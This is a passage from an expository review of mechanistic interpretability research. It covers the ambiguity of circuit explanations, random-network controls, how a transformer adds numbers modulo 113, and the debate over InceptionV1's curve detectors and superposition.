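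The surplus of circuits also comes partly from a weak test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two neurons, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is "A or B". The output is still right if we delete either neuron alone, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass perfectly. A preference for small circuits leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, and no rule that treats the two neurons alike can break it. But if we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it leaves A out. {A} fails in the same way when we set B to 1, so only {A, B} matches the network in both cases. Adding interventions can rule out explanations but never bring new ones in. We know which interventions to use here, but finding them in a large network is an unsolved problem.

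Stronger tests don't remove the whole problem, since the 159 mappings had already passed an intervention test. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks where the search found nothing, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers searched only the sparser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

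Networks trained to compute more logic gates had fewer explanations. When the researchers trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute several gates at once, both counts fell as they added gates, up to four, and then levelled off. A likely reason is that a network with spare neurons can hold extra copies of a computation, while a network computing more gates has less room for them. Language models do many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than a network trained only on XOR. However, they also have far more neurons, and nobody can count all their explanations.

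Méloux and colleagues ran one larger-scale test, on a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

Interchange interventions run into a different problem when the mapping can be complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider mappings that first convert a layer's activations into new values with some reversible function, and then match those values to the algorithm's variables. The function can be a rotation, as in most of the research, but the theory doesn't require that. They proved that if it can be anything at all, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

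- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interchange interventions, which use only values that some input produces. The argument is roughly that a layer's activations determine the input, so an unrestricted mapping can recover the input and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After an intervention, the mapping can set the activations to values that produce the output the algorithm would give. In that case the mapping contains the algorithm, and the test provides no information about the network.

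The result does not apply to the counting network because the network gives some distinct inputs the same activations, which is why we could rule out the rival algorithm. Transformers are unlikely to do this. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a randomly initialised transformer almost certainly gives different inputs different activations.

They also tested this in practice on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With an eight-layer neural network as the mapping, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised models. These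 models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The score shows that the mapping can learn the computation itself even when the model is untrained.

Linear mappings for the model with 410 million parameters came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. The eight-layer mapping, by contrast, scored almost perfectly at every stage, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps.

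A perfect mapping can exist without being easy to learn or useful on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the mappings on names that were not used in training, the scores were low. In another task, one of the algorithms scored around 50% with every type of mapping they used, probably because their mapping network was too small.

### Dead salmon and random networks

Running a method on a network that has learned nothing is generally a useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. Some regions passed the test by chance because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

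The paper proposes a similar check for neural networks. Researchers should apply the whole method to many copies of the network with random weights, and see how often a random copy scores at least as well as the trained network. If k of B random copies do, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

One experiment applied this to BERT, an early transformer language model. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. In this experiment, the probes predicted whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies. This is probably because random layers still pass on information about which words a review contains, and a probe can itself learn that "awful"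 goes with bad reviews. The advantage over the random copies grew in BERT's later layers, but not enough to be significant.

Some probes pass the control. Probes for parts of speech do better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies. In a Pythia model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places clearly do better than those on the random copies by the final layers, although the word vectors already contained much of this information.

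By the same check, the perfect score that Sutter and colleagues report for the eight-layer mapping means little, because random models get it too. A high score for a linear mapping is better evidence. Other methods also need this check, including sparse autoencoders, which can find apparently interpretable features in random transformers. But outperforming a random network is a weak test, as the paper points out. It can't help us choose between explanations that all pass, such as the rival mappings in the XOR networks.

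### Linear, simple or useful explanations

The most common response is to allow only linear mappings. There is a good argument for this, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums and can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to agree, since linear mappings kept pace with the model's own learning, but they say they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they may also compute part of the answer themselves. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear mappings when there is reason to think the variables are linear, and otherwise weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

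Allowing only linear mappings could also miss some stored symbols. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, sometimes store symbols in a way that no linear mapping can recover, though Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Linearity also doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings on groups of ordinary neurons, without any learned conversion.

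Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation, which is a sensible rule of thumb. Geiger and colleagues argue that a system that generalises well has probably found a compact method, so a compact description is more likely to match it. But simplicity didn't single out one explanation in the XOR networks, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different account.

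Some researchers don't require a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. Geiger and colleagues take a version of this view. They accept the theorem's conclusion that a network implements a great many algorithms in a minimal sense, but argue that few of those algorithms explain much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to find the explanation. By this standard, the mappings that failed on new names explain very little, however well they scored on familiar ones. Geiger and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which variables found with linear mappings helped to predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies in a given range when the currency changes.

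Anyone who takes the practical view still needs controls, because a method can also look useful by chance. Those who believe that a network follows one true algorithm also need evidence that rules out the others. In some cases, such evidence may not exist. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian. The two formulations use different quantities to describe the world but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever suits the problem.

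## A transformer that adds numbers modulo 113

The XOR networks have a few dozen weights at most. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm of a transformer with about 227,000 weights. Their analysis became the standard early example of turning trained weights into a readable procedure. The transformer adds numbers modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 50 and 80, the sum is 130 and the remainder is 17.

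The input is three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50. The network has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons, and a residual stream with 128 coordinates. It outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score is taken as its answer.

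Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the rest right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

### Why the weights look like noise

The network's first matrix, the embedding, gives each number a vector of 128 coordinates. A plot of one coordinate for every number from 0 to 112 would be a jagged line. That line is roughly a sum of several smooth waves that repeat at different rates, and the other coordinates mix the same waves in different proportions.

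A Fourier transform separates the waves. It rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus 56 cosines and 56 sines:

value(n) = constant + Σₖ [Aₖ cos(wₖn) + Bₖ sin(wₖn)], where wₖ = 2πk/113

The frequency k is the number of full cycles that a wave completes as n goes from 0 to 113. Rewriting the list as waves doesn't simplify it by itself, since this replaces 113 numbers with 113 others. In a random list, most of the 56 frequencies would typically have sizeable waves. In the trained embedding, only six did, and the later layers used only five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

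Fourier coordinates describe how the weights vary with the input number, regardless of where the network stores them. If we rotated the residual stream, every entry in the embedding would change, but the total size of each frequency component would stay the same.

### How the network adds

For a single frequency w, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and turns b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Each pair of values is a point on a circle, at an angle of wa or wb.
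2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into one whose angle is the sum:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output matrices compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The last expression reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network never has to subtract 113, because adding 113 to a number rotates its angle by a whole number of full turns.

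Take frequency 14. Each step from one number to the next turns the angle by 14 × 360/113, or about 44.6 degrees. After removing full turns, 50 is at 70.1 degrees, which is the point (0.34, 0.94), and 80 is at 328.1 degrees, which is (0.85, −0.53). The second step gives

cos(w(a+b)) = 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53 = 0.79

sin(w(a+b)) = 0.94 × 0.85 − 0.34 × 0.53 = 0.62

This point is at 38.2 degrees, exactly where 17 sits on the circle, so 17 gets a score of 1.

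One frequency is not enough because other answers come too close. Eight steps at frequency 14 make almost a full turn, so 25 gets a score of 0.998. The network solves this by adding the scores from several frequencies, as three of its five show:

| Candidate c | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Frequency 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
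| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.65 | 1.30 |

Step 2 requires products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). A weighted sum can't multiply two activations, but an attention head can, because it multiplies the vector from each position by an attention weight that depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that in two of the four heads, the attention weight on a was close to 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Each of these heads multiplied that weight by vectors containing waves of the same frequency. The other two heads mostly made the embeddings larger.

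### The evidence

The matrices that lead from the neurons to the output scores multiply together into one matrix with 57,856 entries. Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. They then measured the neurons' activations along each direction. For one of them, at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

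44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

The formula for cos(w(a+b)) requires these two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. Across the ten directions, the predicted wave explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

The activations of single neurons were also fairly simple. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using products of waves at one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. We can therefore read a neuron's frequency from its activations, but we need to combine many neurons to get the clean cosine of the sum.

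The researchers then changed the network and measured its loss on the task. Loss is close to 0 when the network gives the right answer a probability near 1, and it is 4.73 when the network gives all 113 answers equal probability.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
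| Keep only the key-frequency terms in the scores | 0.00000007 |

Removing everything outside the predicted structure made the network slightly better, and removing the structure itself made it worse than guessing. Four more networks trained from different random starting weights used the same formulas, with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks, so their raw weights would not match even if we reordered the neurons.

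Understanding the circuit also let Nanda and colleagues follow its formation during training, which the network's answers didn't reveal. They tracked how well the network would do using only its five final frequencies, and how badly it would do without them. The circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes and was largely in place by 9,400, while performance on new pairs was still poor. Test loss fell suddenly only later, as weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, removed what was left of the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely.

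Nanda acknowledges in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the post that preceded the paper, that some details remained unexplained, but he still considers the network successfully reverse-engineered.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They call adding angles the "clock", since it is how we work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. They call the second algorithm the "pizza", because it uses the inside of the circle.

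The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between a and b. On a clock face, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1 modulo 12. Their midpoints lie on one line, which runs through the centre and the point halfway between 12 and 1. Each sum has its own line, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

This requires no multiplication of the inputs. Averaging two points is a weighted sum, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Absolute values are enough to double the midpoint's angle approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two algorithms give slightly different scores:

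clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 (the centre), so the midpoint can't be used to distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

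To test this, Zhong and colleagues compared a normal transformer with one that always paid equal attention to both numbers, which prevented its attention heads from multiplying. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. When they kept only one circle in the equal-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The equal-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b, as expected for the pizza algorithm, while the normal network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

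They also trained networks with attention partway between the two types. As the attention moved closer to the normal type, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and some seemed to combine the two. Many networks fitted neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, had found some version of their algorithm in every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalised.

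### How noisy neurons produce a clean answer

Zhong and colleagues also printed the numbers behind one circle of a pizza network without attention. After they rewrote the weights in terms of the circle's own coordinates, x and y, 44 neurons remained. The first two compute

ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253)

ReLU(−0.164x − 1.100y + 0.205)

and their output weights in one direction are 1.326 and 0.179. The other 42 look just as arbitrary. Yet as the point (x, y) moves around the circle, the weighted sum of all 44 closely follows a single smooth wave that completes two cycles per turn.

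He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how this can happen in networks that add the two inputs before the neurons. Each neuron's input weights follow a wave cos(wn + φ), where the phase φ shifts the wave sideways by a different amount for each neuron. The neuron therefore receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

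For their theory, He and colleagues replace ReLU with squaring, which turns this into

2 cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [1 + cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)]

The neuron's output weight for answer c follows cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly double the phase. Multiplying the two waves gives

½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ½ cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)

The first term favours the right answer and is the same for every neuron. The second depends on φ, so it cancels when the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle. The contribution of the constant 1 cancels too, leaving the pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value. In a 512-neuron ReLU network trained to add modulo 23, He and colleagues found both the doubled phases and the even spread. A single neuron's weights look arbitrary partly because its phase is arbitrary, and only the whole group produces the answer.

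The waves don't have to be smooth. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined ReLU networks whose input weights were nearly square waves, jumping between two values, but whose phases still followed the same kind of rule. Some had trained on so many wrong answers that their accuracy was only 0.40%. The researchers extracted the phases from these networks and used them to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8% accuracy.

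### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one more general algorithm. They liken it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use this way, but each frequency still narrows down the candidates. In the worked example, frequency 14 leaves 17, 25 and 33 as strong candidates, frequency 35 eliminates 25, and frequency 52 eliminates 33. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the counts in trained networks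 fitted a logarithmic curve.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not occur in practice. They looked at the neurons' inputs before the ReLU, including in the original networks from *The Clock and the Pizza*. In both types of network, these values formed a filled disc, which is what midpoints produce, rather than the circle they would form if attention had already added the angles. Two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the pattern held across hundreds of trained networks. In a network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side, the neurons' inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring. A disc is a flattened version of this torus, so they treat the two as one family.

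This is good evidence against the clock as an account of how networks carry out step 2. As with XOR, the explanation had passed demanding tests that didn't rule out a rival. Those tests could easily have missed the problem, because Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to activations after the ReLU, where the products of waves could have come from either attention or the ReLU. The two accounts share the other steps, in which the numbers start on circles and the output favours the c that makes cos(w(a+b−c)) largest. But Zhong and colleagues measured different patterns in the two networks' scores, so whether the networks follow the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail we include in the algorithm.

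### Finding the right coordinates

Modular addition gives researchers a strong hint about which coordinates to use. Numbers that wrap around at 113 fit on a circle, and Fourier analysis is the standard mathematics for functions that repeat. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) used the same hint to find these trigonometric formulas in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

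Earlier researchers found waves at all frequencies in networks that multiply modulo a prime, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong kind of Fourier transform. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and we multiply powers by adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 modulo 113. If we list the numbers in order of their exponents instead of their size, the network becomes as readable as the one that adds, with only a few frequencies in the embedding and neurons that fall into clear groups.

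*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, works out "six months after August" by adding 8 and 6 in base 10 and converting the result back to a month in its late layers. It doesn't add on a 12-month circle, though that would be a sensible guess because months repeat every 12. It does the addition with waves that repeat at intervals such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, using 28 MLP neurons that also handle ordinary sums, weekdays and hours. The researchers confirmed this by swapping activations between ordinary sums and questions about months.

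The arithmetic in that question at least suggested a few coordinates to try. Most of what a language model does has no known formula from which to work out the right directions in advance. For example, nobody can write down the correct function for judging whether a sentence is sarcastic.

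## The cat-and-car neuron and the curve detectors in an image model

There is also no known formula for recognising a dog in a photograph, so researchers have to find out by experiment what the parts of an image network respond to. One of the most closely studied networks is InceptionV1, which Google researchers introduced in 2014. It learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, about a hundred of them dog breeds, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

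In 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI published studies of InceptionV1's neurons in the online journal Distill. They found some of the best early examples of weights that a person can read. They also found the examples that convinced much of the field that neurons are often the wrong unit to study. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a member of the group, argued that the group had misread those examples.

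InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each neuron takes its input from a small window of the previous layer and has a separate activation for each position of that window. The name 3b:379 refers to neuron 379 in layer 3b, the fifth layer, which has 480 neurons.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines and edges. Each responds most strongly to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover nearly the full circle. Nobody trained InceptionV1 to find curves, since the training labels identified only the objects in the pictures.

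The researchers first sorted real images from ImageNet by how strongly each one activated 3b:379. The pictures that activated it most had clear curves at the neuron's preferred angle, and those that activated it less had curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Straight lines left the neuron's weighted sum near zero, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees made it strongly negative, which the ReLU then changed to zero.

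Real images can mislead because objects and shapes occur together. Many of the images that activated neuron 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers calculated how much each activation in the previous layer contributed to 3b:379 by multiplying the activation by its weight into that neuron. They then made pictures of the contributions, which showed the curves in the images.

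The researchers also used feature visualization, in which a program creates an image by repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise one neuron's activation. For the curve detectors, this always produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded the program for making images that differed from each other.

Tuning curves had been misleading for the microprocessor, where they probably picked up only correlations. The curve study avoided this problem by changing the images directly. When the researchers rotated a picture, one detector's activation gradually fell as the next one's rose. They also drew their own curves so that they could vary the angle, radius or colour separately. Some simple drawings raised a detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on real images. Colour and brightness made little difference, and sharp corners produced weaker responses than smooth arcs.

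The label "curve detector" leaves some of the neuron's behaviour unexplained. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and found that strong activations reliably indicated a curve. But strong activations are rare. When the researchers weighted images by their contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of it. The researchers attribute the rest partly to labelling errors, because many of the other images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

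### Reading the weights between curve detectors

The previous layer, 3a, contains simpler curve detectors. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each of them to a detector in 3b, with one weight for each position in the window. Olah and colleagues found that when both detectors prefer the same angle, the large positive weights in this grid form the shape of the curve. The weights around them are small and negative, or zero.

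As a simplified example, suppose the five weights along the arc in such a grid are 0.4 and the other twenty are −0.1. If the earlier detector's activation is 1 at the five points on the arc and 0 elsewhere, the sum is 5 × 0.4 = 2. If its activation is 1 everywhere, as it might be for a repeating texture of small curves, the sum is 2 − 20 × 0.1 = 0. The later neuron therefore responds to one long curve made of short ones, but not to a surface covered in them.

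The other grids fit the same explanation. Earlier detectors that prefer the opposite angle have negative weights all along the curve. If the preferred angle differs only slightly, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve that matches it better. The pattern rotates as the preferred angle rotates. We could see an arc in the 25 weights without knowing what the earlier neuron detects, but we couldn't interpret it.

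This account leaves out some details. InceptionV1 gets from layer 3a to layer 3b in two steps with a ReLU between them, and the researchers ignored that ReLU when they multiplied the two steps' weights together. They also left many smaller weights unexplained.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested their understanding by building curve detectors themselves. In *Curve Circuits*, they set all the weights of a small network by hand, using the main ideas of the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. The hand-made neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did to drawn curves with a range of radii and angles. Marr, and later Lillicrap and Kording, treated the ability to build something as a test of understanding it, and the curve detectors pass that test on a small scale. But the results on drawn curves don't show how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs if the hand-made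 neurons replaced its own.

The group expected the curve detectors to take a week, but spent months on them. They think the basic function of most neuron families takes much less time to identify.

Weights deeper in the network are also readable. Over three layers, one group of neurons detects dog heads facing left and another detects those facing right, and each group inhibits the other through negative weights. Later neurons have positive weights from both groups, so they respond to a head facing either way. The positions of the weights also match what the neurons detect. For example, a neuron for a head with a neck is excited by a head only on the correct side of the neck.

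### The cat-and-car neuron and the hidden car

Neuron 4e:55, several layers further on, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that these have nothing in common, because the synthesised images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A weight from this neuron to a later one is hard to interpret because the later neuron might be using it to detect cats or cars.

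A second example suggested why such neurons exist. Layer 4c has a neuron that detects cars by responding to car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues expected to find another car detector in the next layer, but the car neuron fed into several neurons that seemed to detect mostly dogs. Because the network had already detected cars separately, the mixing did not look like a failure to tell cars from dogs.

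Olah and colleagues called this "superposition" and proposed that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so the network could store both in the same neurons and separate them later. Suppose a dog raises neurons A and B by equal amounts, while a car raises only A. A later neuron with weights of 1 from A and −1 from B would get zero for the dog and a positive value for the car. Sharing neurons saves them only if some later neuron can recover the car like this.

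Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* explains that if a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. In the earlier example, each of the two coordinates mixed positivity with formality, although two coordinates were enough to represent them separately. The same post mentions image-model neurons that respond to both poetry and dice, so the cat-and-car neuron is not the only one that responds to seemingly unrelated things.

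The curve study had already solved one such puzzle, neuron 4a:406, which seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, which explains all three responses.

### Cammarata's second look

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected the original reading of both examples. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, found the car circuit with Olah in 2019. He writes that it was the only such circuit they published and the only one he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. He also writes that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to represent the car.

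*推翻一切！* (Gao, 2026), a report on the essay for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how Cammarata's team reached this view. They had AI agents trace how the car signal affects later layers and cut connections to see what changed. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks symmetrical. The car signal passes through these neurons to later neurons for both cars and dogs. The neurons had looked like dog detectors because ImageNet has so many dogs. When a program synthesises an image for a neuron that responds to anything facing forwards, it tends to converge on a dog.

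Cammarata's account is reasonable, but it is harder to distinguish from superposition than it sounds, because both allow weights from the "dog" neurons to later car neurons. In Cammarata's account, a later car neuron uses "facing the camera" as one clue among several. Under superposition, it would combine the dog neurons so that dogs cancel out and cars remain. Cammarata's important claim is that nothing does this. If this is right, the original example of superposition was mistaken and the hypothesis loses its first evidence, but that wouldn't show that superposition never happens.

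For the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, the team adjusted the image-synthesis program to stay closer to how real images activate the network. They also looked at what makes the neuron's weighted sum most negative. Gao reports that they concluded the neuron detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame, the fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

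The V-shape explanation contradicts the original study, which looked for a shared property and ruled it out. The explanation is specific enough to test in the way the researchers tested curve detectors. Plain drawings of Vs should activate the neuron strongly, and cars with flat fronts should activate it less than cars with pointed ones. The explanation also has to account for the neuron's response to cat legs. Negative pre-activations help identify the pattern, but the ReLU sets them all to zero, so later layers can't use this neuron to distinguish a round object from one that only slightly mismatches the pattern.

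### A version of the network with readable neurons

The last layer of InceptionV1 was the hardest to read, and the original group found almost no interpretable neurons there. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools, which made the problem look worse. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easily interpretable, and that the rest of the network is broadly readable too.

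The modified network is good evidence that a network with this many neurons, trained on these photographs, need not have polysemantic neurons. It is weaker evidence about why the original had them, because the original might have had superposition that the new architecture removed. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original architecture and followed its least readable neurons during training. They seemed to grow into neighbouring concepts, not unrelated ones.

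He also trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, neurons in the smaller versions should have responded to unrelated things. According to the essay, they instead covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific cars.

Gao describes an even harsher test, in which Cammarata cut layer 3b of the original network from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information could not bypass the narrow layer. All ten neurons were still interpretable, but each detected a broader range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced the ten separate curve detectors, and two others detected different kinds of circle.

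How much this counts against superposition depends partly on how well the squeezed network still classified photographs. A network with too few neurons can mix features, merge them into broader ones, or drop some. Merging "curve at 30 degrees" with "curve at 60 degrees" keeps each neuron readable but loses the angle, which superposition is supposed to preserve.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the neurons that still seem polysemantic to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to respond to something related, then to something related to that. In his example from a language model, a neuron detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

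In Gao's example from images, the set of things a neuron responds to begins with yellow rapeseed flowers and extends along one path to other yellow things and along another to round things. It also comes to include dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

Recursive generalization differs from superposition in why things share a neuron. In superposition, a network puts features together because they rarely interfere with each other. Many other arrangements would have worked almost as well, so researchers can learn almost nothing from the grouping. With recursive generalization, each addition has a reason that researchers can discover by following the neuron through training. Cammarata says the idea first appeared in a 2021 paper he worked on, before he had watched neurons grow, and that it has held up everywhere he has looked since.

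But people can easily invent a chain of associations afterwards. With enough steps, they could connect cats to cars, or dogs to broccoli, even if the network had combined them at random. The order in which a neuron acquires its responses is better evidence, because if the chain is real, each new response should be close to one the neuron already has. It would also help to show that these chains are shorter than those people can find between randomly chosen things.

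Recursive generalization also doesn't make every weight easy to read. If "iy" and "do it yourself" both activate a neuron, a later neuron receives the same signal from both unless other neurons help distinguish them. Anyone reading the weight between these neurons still has to know which of the two meanings it matters for. This is easier when the meanings are related, since later neurons may treat them similarly, but a neuron's history doesn't guarantee that.

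### How readability was judged, and what critics answered

Cammarata presents the essay as informal research and a working hypothesis. His evidence about the image model comes from the essay's experiments and from an online browser where readers can inspect the modified network's neurons. The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is about language models, and so is a critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

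The figure of 99–100% counts neurons whose behaviour is easy to interpret. It does not mean that anyone has tested each one as thoroughly as the curve detectors, or rebuilt it by hand. Cammarata warns that in his similar figures for language models, the share of neurons with one job depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included. The same problem arises in InceptionV1. Neuron 3b:379 is clearly a curve detector when it activates strongly, but barely more than half of its average output came from inputs labelled as curves.

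A useful control would be to apply the same tools and standards to random combinations of neurons. If most of those also looked readable, a score of 99% would be weak evidence that neurons are unusually readable. Tigges and colleagues include a comparison with random directions for language models.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's interview with Cammarata and the reactions it collected to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of addition modulo 113, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the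 leading models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible because they measure different things. Someone could accurately label every neuron in a network and still be unable to explain how thousands of them together produce a particular answer. None of these three reported criticisms is a specific objection to the V shapes or the car circuit.

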